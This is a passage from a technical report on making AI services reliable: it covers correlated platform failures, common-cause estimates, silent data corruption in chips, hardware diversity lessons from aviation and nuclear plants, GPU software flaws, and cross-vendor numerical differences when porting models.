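The formula comes from the variance in the share of failed systems. If each system is assigned 1 when it has failed and 0 when it is working, and this value has variance v, the share of N independent systems that have failed has variance v/N. A correlation of r between systems multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)r. Setting the result equal to v/n, the variance for n independent systems, and solving for n gives the formula.

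Ten systems with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones, and at 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more systems never raises the effective number above 1/r, where r is the pairwise correlation. That limit is 10 at a correlation of 0.1 and 2 at 0.5.

The assumptions of equal failure rates and equal correlations rarely hold exactly. With two services in Memphis and a third in Virginia, for example, the correlation would not be the same for every pair. More seriously, the formula describes only how much the share of systems that are down varies. This helps in deciding how much spare capacity to hold, but it does not give the probability that all the systems are down at once.

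The two platforms with a β of 10% fail together with probability 0.108%. Their correlation is about 0.1, so their effective number is 1.82. Treating them as 1.82 independent platforms would give a joint failure probability of 0.01 to the power of 1.82, or 0.023%. The correct figure is nearly five times as high because, when failures are rare, even a small correlation has a large effect on the joint rate.

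### Why pairs are not enough

Knowing exactly how often each pair of systems fails together is not enough to determine how often three or more all fail together. For example, systems A and B might each fail half the time, independently of each other. The table shows the four equally likely outcomes for A and B, with two possible rules for when a third system, C, fails.

| A | B | C fails if exactly one of A and B fails | C fails if A and B do the same thing |
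|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Works | Works | Works | Fails |

Suppose backups A and B each fail half the time, independently of each other. If a third backup, C, fails only when exactly one of them does, the three never fail together. If C fails only when A and B both fail or both work, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C fails at random half the time, regardless of the others, all three fail together an eighth of the time. In every case, C fails half the time and has zero correlation with either A or B, so the effective number of backups is 3.

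The problem also arises at realistic failure rates, which are below one half. Lagos and Ávila set up six models of component failure so that 5% of a component's failures came from events that also disabled any given other component. In a system of 30 components, the average number lost at the first failure ranged from 1.05 to 1.91, depending on the model. At 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15.

In one of the models, most failures are isolated, but a rare shock disables all 30 components at once. At the 5% setting, such a shock arrives about once in every 20 average component lifetimes. In another model, shocks come often and each gives every component a 5% chance of failing, so in practice no shock disables all 30. The two models give the same failure pattern for any pair of components, so a firm that relies on three platforms has to count how often all three fail together. It cannot work this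 out from a table of pairs.

### Counting failures in logs and test sets

The first step with incident logs is to decide what counts as a failure, such as an error rate above 5% for at least five minutes. The overlap on 3 September 2026 was 34 or 93 minutes, depending on the definition. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, counts an event as a common-cause failure only if it meets four written criteria. An AI operator can use a simpler rule, as long as it writes the rule before looking at the data.

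The firm then divides the year into equal slots and sorts them into four groups: both platforms worked, only the first failed, only the second failed, or both failed. Suppose each platform failed in 88 of the year's 8,760 hours, including nine hours when both failed. If the failures were independent, both platforms would be expected to fail together in about 0.9 hours. The firm can calculate the joint failure rate (9 in 8,760, or 0.10%) and the correlation (about 0.09) without knowing what caused the failures.

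Causes matter when estimating β, the share of a platform's failures that come from a common cause. It is easy to divide by all incidents instead of by that platform's failures. Suppose 45 incidents stopped only the first platform, 45 stopped only the second, and ten stopped both through a common cause. Common causes account for 10% of the 100 incidents, but each platform failed 55 times, so β is 10/55, or about 18%.

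Logs can also leave out the failures that matter most. A backup that receives no traffic may be broken without anyone knowing, so the firm should send it test requests continuously. These requests will not test whether the backup could carry the full load, which it has to do only when the main platform is down.

To measure how often both systems give wrong answers, the firm uses a graded test set instead of the log. It puts the same questions to both systems and sorts them into the same four groups. Suppose each system gets 200 of 2,000 questions wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. The joint failure rate is 3%, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

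*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much of the improvement expected from independent failures a majority vote actually delivers. The same measure can be applied to a backup that takes over perfectly. Here, independent failures would cut the firm's failure rate from 10% to 1%, but the actual rate falls only to 3%, so the firm gets seven of the nine percentage points, or 78% of the expected improvement. The two platforms with a β of 10% score 90%, although they fail together eleven times as often as independent platforms would. The measure helps in judging whether a backup is worth its cost, but not in judging the remaining risk.

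The questions have to resemble real traffic, because a set with too many hard questions inflates the joint failure rate even more than the individual rates. If the firm has only separate scores for each system, it can still improve on the estimate that assumes independence by sorting the questions into types. It multiplies the two failure rates within each type, then averages the products, weighted by how common each type is. With the figures and the contract, this gives 5% instead of 4%. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use such a number to limit the reliability a firm may claim. Questions of the same type still vary in difficulty, so the true joint failure rate is probably higher.

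Measuring the actual pair is also safer than relying on results for similar pairs. Both models of difficulty describe averages over many possible versions, and individual combinations differ widely. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 versions of a program each ran a million test cases. Groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

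### Why a few clean years prove little

The 60 shared errors in the test give a fairly precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests, runs from about 2.3% to 3.8%. If the systems had shared only two errors, the interval would run from 0.01% to 0.36%, with the top about thirty times the bottom.

Outage logs are worse in this respect because bad hours come in runs. The nine shared hours might be nine short incidents or one long one. If they all came from one incident, the firm has seen only one event and should calculate the interval from the number of incidents. One joint incident in a year is consistent with a true rate as low as one every 40 years or as high as five or six a year.

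Even if no joint failures have occurred, the number of trials puts an upper limit on how likely they are. If the probability of joint failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence p is no higher than that. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Littlewood and colleagues say that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to show that a system fails no more than once in 1,000. The same calculation determines how many requests a canary must handle before a lack of errors is good evidence of a low error rate.

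For outages, the rule uses years instead of trials. After three years without a joint outage, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that such outages happen no more than once a year on average. To show that they happen no more than once a decade, it would need 30 years without one. If the true rate were one every five years, the firm would still have a 55% chance of seeing none in three years.

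Three years without a joint outage cannot rule out a rate of one a year, and if each lasts seven hours, both platforms are down for 0.08% of the time. Treating each hour as a separate trial gives a misleadingly low upper limit of 0.011% (3 divided by the 26,280 hours in three years), which is almost exactly what independence predicts for two platforms that are each down 1% of the time.

The clean years must also come from the firm's current system. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every repair and counting only the trials since then. AI services change their models, drivers and data centres so often that, under this rule, a three-year record might shrink to a few weeks. The rule is probably too strict for minor updates, but a move such as Anthropic's into Memphis would reset the count for a firm that used Grok as its backup.

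Even an industry with a shared database struggles to estimate how often backups fail together. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events at American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Complete common-cause failures, the strictest category, fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety, but they warn that it will make future estimates more and more difficult. Analysts compensate by starting from data on other equipment and adjusting as evidence comes in. The choice of equipment affects the estimate, since the starting values for strainers are two to three times those for components in general, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% lower than the general values.

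*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often it fails along with others. The same is likely to be true of AI platforms. A firm can take the individual failure rates from its own logs and then try several values of β, the share of downtime due to common causes, such as 1%, 10% and 30%. If two platforms are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, these values imply that both will be down at once for between 1.7 and 26.7 hours a year. If the firm could not cope with 26.7 hours, it needs a plan for working without either platform, or evidence strong enough to rule out the higher values of β.

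## Deciding which faults different chips guard against

Whether a second kind of chip would help depends on how many of the common causes of failure lie in the chip and its software, and even a high β does not show this. The safety standard IEC 61508 divides hardware faults into two classes. A random fault comes from physical wear or damage in one device and appears at an unpredictable time. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the design, manufacturing or operation of the device, and it remains until someone corrects the mistake.

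Spare chips of the same kind protect only against random faults. In 1994 users found that Intel's new Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly because some entries were missing from a table inside the chip. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. A second Pentium would have given the same wrong answer, but Intel's previous model, the 486, or another company's processor would have revealed the error. Intel could not correct the chips with an update, and set aside $475 million for replacements and unusable stock.

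### Chips that return wrong answers

Most random faults are easy to handle because the chip stops or reports an error, but with silent data corruption it does neither. Chips protect their memory with codes that detect and repair errors, but much of their arithmetic circuitry has no such protection. If a defective circuit returns a wrong result, the program continues with it. Meta traced missing rows in a data-processing program's output to a processor core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The same core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly, so it would have passed a test that used that calculation instead.

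Google engineers Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that they found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, which they blamed on minor manufacturing defects. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gave more precise figures from Google. It estimated that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests miss, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. The second figure comes from long tests Google ran on some of the chips it had withdrawn. These tests are not exhaustive, so the true number is probably higher. Meta's 2025 account of its AI hardware also gave a rate of about one fault per thousand devices.

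A defective chip keeps giving wrong answers, but only occasionally. Google inserted checks into thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. Accelerators already known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of continuous work. The median for defective CPUs (general-purpose processors) was similar, at 820,000.

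These rates are roughly consistent with what happens in training. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators has about 16 defective ones, which together produce a wrong output about every three days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training on a Meta cluster of that size, or one every nine days. It also cites a Google estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both reported rates are lower than the calculated one, but many wrong outputs do no visible harm.

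Silent corruption causes a small share of the interruptions in these clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists the interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silent corruption together caused 37 of them, or 5.5%, while faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 155. The 37 took more work, because engineers often had to investigate them by hand.

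### Finding the bad chip

Operators discover most defective chips after deployment. On one of Google's server platforms, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, and later tests found another 29%. Crash patterns and other signs of malfunction revealed 49%, and checks inside important programs found the remaining 10%.

Meta uses three methods to detect hardware faults. Fleetscanner runs tests during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting from a few milliseconds to a few seconds alongside ordinary work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for errors in ordinary programs that recur on the same core, so it needs no tests. Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

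Google uses a similar rule for CPUs. It suspects a core that accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes within 30 days, if there are at least five crashes and they happen in at least three different places in the code. A software bug would tend to cause crashes in the same place each time. More than 70% of the cores this rule flagged turned out to corrupt data.

An AI operator can tell a random fault from a systematic one by moving the failing work to another chip of the same kind. If the error does not recur there, the first chip is probably defective. If it does, the cause is more likely to be in the chip's design, the software or the model. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers found a faulty server in much this way, by reversing the order in which they had assigned parts of the model to servers.

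One check that takes little computation is to look for results that cannot be right, such as infinity or "not a number", the value a chip returns for a calculation like zero divided by zero. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and compared its output with that of a healthy one. Only about 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or not a number. About half were zeros, and the other 48% were wrong numbers that looked ordinary. The average corrupted run contained some 24,000 wrong values, so checking every value would probably catch more than 1% of defects, but it would still miss many.

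A surer method is to do the same work on two chips and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Adding a third chip triples it, but allows the majority result to be accepted when the chips disagree. Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the work. Since a defective chip keeps making mistakes, the sample will catch it eventually, though some wrong answers will get out first. For training, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes watching for suspicious updates to the model and recomputing the latest step when one appears. None of these methods needs a second kind of chip. Comparison is easier between identical chips, because different kinds round numbers slightly differently even when both are working properly.

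### How far defects depend on the product line

Google found chips that silently corrupt data on all 11 of the computing platforms it examined, which came from several vendors and four generations. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 chips per million. Mitra and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences, because the older platforms have been running for longer and a low rate may only reflect immature tests for that platform. Google does not name the platforms, so a buyer could not use the figures to choose a chip. Changing vendors might lower the rate, but there is no sign that the rate would fall close to zero.

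However, defects in chips of the same kind are not completely independent. Google sent some defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and 28% of these had defects that the makers' tests could not detect. A gap in the tests lets the same type of defect through on any chip in that line. *LLM-PRISM* adds that heavy training workloads can activate defects that lay dormant during factory testing, so training a demanding new model might expose many weak chips in the same week.

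Even then, most of a service would keep working. If one chip in a thousand is defective and each server runs a model on eight chips, about 0.8% of the servers contain a defective chip. An operator can cover that loss with ordinary spares if it can tell which servers to withdraw. Long training runs are more fragile, because thousands of chips exchange results at every step and one defective chip can spoil the work of all the others.

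### Flaws that affect a whole product line

Software flaws can reach a much larger share of machines. In September 2024 the security company Wiz reported a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to Nvidia's GPUs. A container packages a program with everything it needs and is supposed to keep it separate from other programs on the same machine. The flaw could let a malicious container take control of the machine it runs on. Wiz estimated that it affected more than 35% of cloud environments. AI providers that let customers run their own containers on shared machines were the most exposed, because one customer might have reached another's data.

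Wiz told Nvidia about the flaw on 1 September, and Nvidia released a corrected version on 26 September. Operators then had to install it themselves, directly or through the GPU Operator, a tool that manages the toolkit across a cluster. They had to update again in July 2025, after Wiz found what Techzine noted was its second critical flaw in the toolkit within a year. Techzine also noted that virtually all the large cloud companies used the toolkit. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists new versions of both the toolkit and the GPU Operator as the fix.

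AMD GPUs, but not more Nvidia ones, would have helped against both flaws, because the toolkit works only with Nvidia's. A cheaper defence was to connect GPUs to containers by a different method. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* explains that the company's AI edition of Linux escaped the 2025 flaw because it uses such a method, and Wiz had found that the same method was safe from the 2024 flaw. A firm can therefore get some of the benefit of diversity by varying the software on identical chips.

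A newer chip generation often shares a driver with older ones from the same vendor. On 30 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws, and Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counted 98 in the GPU driver, including some in the firmware (software stored on the device). HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reported that the fixes covered Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, three generations launched between 2014 and 2017. A firm that kept Pascal chips as a backup for Volta chips would have had to patch both.

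Attackers use such flaws. On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that someone had exploited vulnerabilities in Nvidia's driver to break into its Gwangju region and install malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) dates the first recorded attempt to 29 November. The intruder reached a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. According to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026), some customers' machines on that hypervisor showed traces of outside communication, and investigators were still working out how far the breach extended. NHN Cloud has not said which flaws the attacker used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the September patches would have stopped the attack.

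Vendors can also make the same mistake separately. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination could let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory. It did not find the problem on Nvidia's GPUs. A firm with AMD chips would have had a safe platform to move to if its other chips were from Nvidia, but not if they were from Apple.

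A second vendor keeps a service running when a flaw forces the firm to shut down one platform. But it also makes secrets harder to protect, because an attacker who wants the model weights or customers' data can get them from whichever platform is weaker. If each platform independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of losing both falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one leaks its data rises to 9.75%.

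### Dissimilar computers in aircraft and nuclear plants

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was Boeing's first full fly-by-wire aircraft. Computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the control surfaces. Each of the three primary flight computers has three separate processing lanes, one with an Intel processor, one with a Motorola and one with an AMD. In each computer, one lane issues commands while the other two check it. If a design error disabled every Intel processor on board, each computer would still have two working lanes.

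All nine lanes ran the same program, but Boeing used three different compilers to translate it, so a compiler bug would also affect only one lane in each computer. Boeing had planned to use separately written programs as well but dropped the idea during development. An error in the program itself could therefore still have affected every lane. An error of this kind destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when its main and backup guidance computers ran the same code and failed within a tenth of a second of each other. The computers were identical, but different processors would probably not have saved the rocket, because the fault was in the code, which tried to store a number in a space too small for it.

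Boeing accepted the cost of three processors because regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or around 340,000 years. Nobody could test a processor for long enough to rule out a design error, so the engineers arranged the computers to keep one such error from destroying the aircraft.

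The whole control system was difficult to build. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that the final version of the key flight-control software arrived 11 months late, and that Boeing abandoned a conservative development strategy in its hurry to meet the delivery date. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the dissimilar processors.

Nuclear regulators start from the consequences of a common failure. Since 1993 the NRC has asked applicants to suppose that one software fault disables a plant's digital protection system, and to work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the plant could not handle an accident without that system, it needs a backup that is unlikely to have the same fault. The backup may do a different job and may be simpler. Applicants don't need a backup if the protection system is diverse enough internally or simple enough to test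 completely. Since 2023 they can also use risk estimates to argue that less diversity is enough.

Guidance written for the NRC in 1994 also ranks ways of making equipment diverse. From best to worst, they are fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers, fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer, the same design from different manufacturers, and different versions of one design. A new GPU generation that reuses much of the old one's circuitry and driver is closest to the last category, even if it is much faster.

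AI serving differs from both cases in ways that weaken the argument for dissimilar chips. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but most AI services can return an error and let the user try again. They are also down far more often than once in a billion hours, and at 99% availability a rare design error in a chip would add little to total downtime. Boeing could spread the cost of its design over decades of flights with software that seldom changed, but an AI operator has to adapt and retest each new model on every platform it keeps. Lanes in a flight computer can also compare commands within narrow limits, whereas two good answers from a language model may share few words. These differences matter less when a model controls machinery or medical equipment that cannot safely pause. Even there, a simple backup of the kind the NRC allows may be cheaper than a second kind of accelerator.

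### Comparing the three options

A firm can estimate the benefit of a second vendor from the causes of its joint failures. The two platforms with a β of 10%, for example, are down at the same time for about 9.5 hours a year. If a third of the common causes lie in the chip, its driver or its compiler, a completely different second platform would lower β to about 6.7% and the joint downtime to 6.6 hours. It would not reduce joint downtime if none of the common causes lie in those parts.

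The public record suggests that using different chips often guards against only a small share of outages. A second kind of chip would have prevented none of OpenAI's outages of 4 March, 23 July and 25 July 2026, which began in scheduling, networking and configuration. Losses of quality may be different, since two of the three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were specific to its TPU servers. A handful of published incidents is too few to estimate the share reliably, so a firm should count its own incidents.

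The table assumes that spare chips run the same software versions as the main ones. If spares of the same kind still ran the previous driver, a bug introduced by an update would not affect them.

| Fault | More of the same chip | A second generation from the same vendor | A second vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random defect that stops a chip | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Silent data corruption from a defective chip | Helps if something compares results | Helps, but healthy chips may differ slightly | Helps, but healthy chips differ more |
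| Design error in the chip | No help | Helps if the new design replaced the faulty part | Usually helps |
| Driver or firmware fault | No help | Helps only if the fault is specific to one generation | Usually helps |
| Compiler bug | No help | Sometimes helps, because the compiler produces different instructions | Helps unless both use the same compiler software |
| Security flaw in the vendor's software | No help | Rarely helps | Keeps the service running, but gives attackers a second target |
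| Defect or shortage at a shared foundry or memory supplier | No help | Little help | Helps only if the second vendor uses other suppliers |
| Power cut, network fault or bad configuration that reaches both platforms | No help | No help | No help |
| Model error from shared weights | No help | No help | No help |

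## Running one model on several kinds of chip

A second vendor's chips protect a service only if the model works as well on them as on the original ones. Engineers must therefore qualify a new platform before sending users to it. They port the model's operations, choose a numerical precision and compile the model for the new chip. They then compare the model's outputs and its scores on graded tasks with those from the old platform, and keep monitoring its quality once it has users. The two comparisons form an equivalence test, a check that one model gives acceptably similar output on two platforms. Deciding how much difference to accept is the hard part, because two platforms that both work properly still give slightly different outputs.

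### How rounding changes an answer

Many services run their models in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Between 1 and 2, it can store only values about 0.0078 apart, such as 1 and 1.0078, and the chip rounds everything else to the nearest of them. Two chips that are both working correctly can therefore get different totals if they add the same numbers in a different order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. A chip that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.0043, then adds 1 to get 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078. A chip that adds 0.0016 and 1 first rounds the sum down to 1, then adds 0.0027 and rounds down to 1 again.

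A model's answer depends on billions of such additions, and each kind of chip divides them among its circuits differently. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a single matrix calculation that came to 0.99999994 on Nvidia's A100 and 0.99999905 on its H100. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the A100 with AMD's MI210 and traced one source of the differences to the instructions that multiply blocks of numbers. About 98% of the results still differed when both chips handled the blocks in the same order, but all 15,552 results agreed exactly when both chips added the products one at a time.

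These tiny differences matter when two tokens (words or parts of words) are almost equally likely to come next. In one case recorded by Yuan's team, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A model that always picks the most likely token would therefore write "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Because each token it picks depends on the ones before it, the two answers can diverge from that point.

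Most tokens are not at risk of changing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times, alongside a varying mix of other requests, on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The effect was about the same size on all four chips. However, longer answers are more likely to change somewhere. If one token in 1,000 changes, an answer of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of containing a change, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

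The measurements by Fuadi and colleagues fit this pattern. Jais, an Arabic-centred model whose answers averaged 12.5 tokens, answered 93.5% of questions identically on the Nvidia and AMD chips. OLMoE, whose answers all ran to 1,024 tokens, did so for 34%, although other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

### Porting and compiling

A model consists of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and a new chip needs a working version of each. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how well five chips meet this need. They cut up about 4,000 published models, joined random pieces into 100,000 new ones of about 1,000 operations each, and ran each new model on every chip with the same random inputs. They counted two outputs as equal if every number matched to within 0.0005 plus 0.01% of its value.

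| Chip | Operations it can accelerate | Models that agreed with Nvidia | Models that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | Baseline | Under 0.1% |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Apple M4 Pro (in a Mac) | 332 | 86% | 2.2% |

The agreement rates cover the 87,840 models that ran on all five chips. The last column is for the newer of two compilers in PyTorch, the software framework that most of these models use. On the Huawei and Apple chips, about 1.1% of models also gave different results after being compiled than before.

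Those two chips lack some operations, including arithmetic on compressed weights and fast versions of attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Engineers have to write replacements or accept slower versions. Sometimes the software moves an unsupported operation to the CPU without warning, so the ported model seems to work but runs slowly.

Faulty operations are more dangerous than missing ones because the program keeps running. Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations on Huawei's chip and 11 on Apple's. One common operation, padding, adds extra elements around a table. On the Apple chip, it overwrote existing values with corrupted ones when the padding was large. The chips also treat impossible calculations differently. If a program divides a positive whole number by zero, Nvidia's chip returns 4,294,967,295, Apple's returns 0, and AMD's returns the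 original number plus one. Some operations on the Apple chip turned "not a number" values into zeros, which would hide them from a check that uses them to detect silent data corruption.

Seven of the flaws were in PyTorch itself. One could make its older compiler hang, which happened on all five chips. A firm that buys chips from two vendors but runs PyTorch on both therefore still depends on shared software, which belongs on its dependency map.

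The agreement rates are a poor guide to how a production language model would behave. The tests used random pieces with random inputs and produced no text, so a mismatch does not mean that a model gave a wrong answer. A company porting one model needs only the operations that model uses, and its engineers can replace the faulty ones. Each test also ran on a single chip, but large models run on many, and communication between chips can add further differences.

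The tolerance is also much tighter than BF16 precision allows. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. In the tests by Fuadi and colleagues, Jais's logits typically differed by about 0.5 between the Nvidia and AMD chips, roughly a thousand times the fixed part of the tolerance. AMD's 99.8% therefore does not mean that 99.8% of a chatbot's output would match. The test is more useful for finding broken operations before they reach a real model.

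### Choosing a precision

Higher precision makes rounding differences smaller but takes more memory and time. Yuan's team measured how much it helps by running four language models in 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The models always chose the most likely token, so every configuration should have given the same answers.

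The worst case was a small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In BF16, its score had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format, neither varied. But the test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only about 1 point. Small test sets can make two equivalent platforms look very different.

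FP32 roughly doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32, using 34% less memory than full FP32. Fuadi and colleagues tested a version of LayerCast on AMD's MI210. It took 3.15 times as long as BF16 and reduced the average squared difference from Nvidia's logits by 43%. When they left the layers that needed the most computation in BF16, they kept 94% of that improvement and the model took 1.3 times as long as BF16.

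FP16, another 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but cannot store numbers above 65,504. One layer of Jais produced values of around 120,000, so the model gave unusable output in FP16.

Raising precision on only one platform can also make outputs match less closely. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. When it ran in FP32 on the AMD chip while the Nvidia chip still rounded to BF16, the logits from the two chips differed more, and more tokens went to different sub-networks. With FP32 on both chips, 98.4% of its answers were identical. For an operator who wants consistent answers, using the same precision on every chip may matter more than raising it on some of them.

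Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tried to eliminate the differences between GPUs' results. Their system, ReproFuse, makes every GPU do the same additions in the same order, which depends only on the size of the matrices. It avoids the chips' fast matrix units, whose inner workings vary between generations, and uses an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction instead. An international standard specifies that instruction's result to the last bit.

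The team compared three generations of Nvidia GPU on 12 combinations of model and test. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. LayerCast cut this to 0.51% or less. ReproFuse eliminated the differences in 11 of the combinations and left one differing problem in the twelfth. That difference came from a part of the model that ReproFuse does not control. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

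It is still slow compared with normal serving. Its matrix calculations took 2.4 times as long as on the fast matrix units when the model was generating text, and 5.6 times as long when it was processing a prompt. For most chatbots, that is a large slowdown to accept for identical wording. It may be worthwhile where an auditor has to reproduce an answer exactly, or in a test system, where engineers could treat any difference as a bug. Cooper and colleagues describe identical results across vendors as an open problem, so for now a firm with both Nvidia and AMD chips has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

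### Comparing outputs and scores

If engineers compare answers that each platform writes on its own, one harmless difference in token choice changes everything after it. AWS's tools for Trainium avoid this by giving both versions the same reference text at every step and comparing only their logits for the next token. By default, the tools allow a difference of about 1.1% for the five most likely tokens and 5% across the whole vocabulary.

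Huawei's *Logits Collection and Comparison* suggests a limit of 0.005 for BF16 on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Jais would fail that test on AMD's chip, where its average divergence from the Nvidia version was 0.0071, even though 93.5% of its answers were the same. Llama 3.1 8B would pass on the same two chips, with an average of 0.0002. A fixed limit can therefore reject a sound port of one model and miss a real fault in another.

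It is safer to measure how much the outputs vary when nothing is wrong. AWS recommends comparing the Trainium version with reference versions in both FP32 and BF16. The gap between the two references shows how much difference rounding alone can make. If the Trainium version is much further from the FP32 reference than the BF16 reference is, engineers should look for a bug.

Task scores show whether the differences matter to users. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B on H100 and A100 GPUs using 25,282 questions. About 690 answers (2.7%) switched between right and wrong, and the model got roughly 35 more questions right on the A100s. Just repeating the test on the same H100s changed 1.3% of the results.

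The statistical test they recommend ignores questions on which the two platforms agree. If the platforms are equally good, each changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With 690 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about 26 (the square root of 690), so a lead of 35 is unremarkable.

This method is much more sensitive than comparing two total scores. A difference of 26 questions is 0.10 percentage points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would put the typical chance difference at 0.44 points, and so would miss declines much larger than 0.10 points. When Kübler and colleagues stored part of the model's working memory in an 8-bit format, its score fell by 0.79 points, and their test clearly showed that the loss was real. In another case, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model scored 18% instead of 57%.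 It did far better in different serving software, so they suspected a bug in the original software.

Serving software can change answers even without a bug. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five serving programs and found that with one of them, answers to difficult science questions could diverge from the reference as early as the twelfth token. An operator should therefore test the combination of chip and software that users will get. The prompts also have to be identical across test runs. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the day's date, and Cooper's team found that runs on different days could appear to differ on up to 37.6% of problems for that reason alone.

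Even a sensitive test can miss some faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests but the model recovers from nine out of ten of the resulting mistakes, the score falls by less than 0.1 points, which is within the noise of a test with 25,000 questions. A test that sends questions straight to a server also cannot detect a routing system that sends users to the wrong server. Operators have to catch both kinds of fault in live service.

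### Anthropic's three bugs

Three bugs affected Claude in August and September 2025, even though Anthropic had what it called strict standards for equivalence across its TPU, Nvidia and Trainium servers.

| Bug | Began | Models | Where | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service and, much less often, Amazon's and Google's clouds | Fix began on 4 September and was complete by 16 September, except on Amazon's cloud |
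| Wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Compiler flaw dropped likely tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

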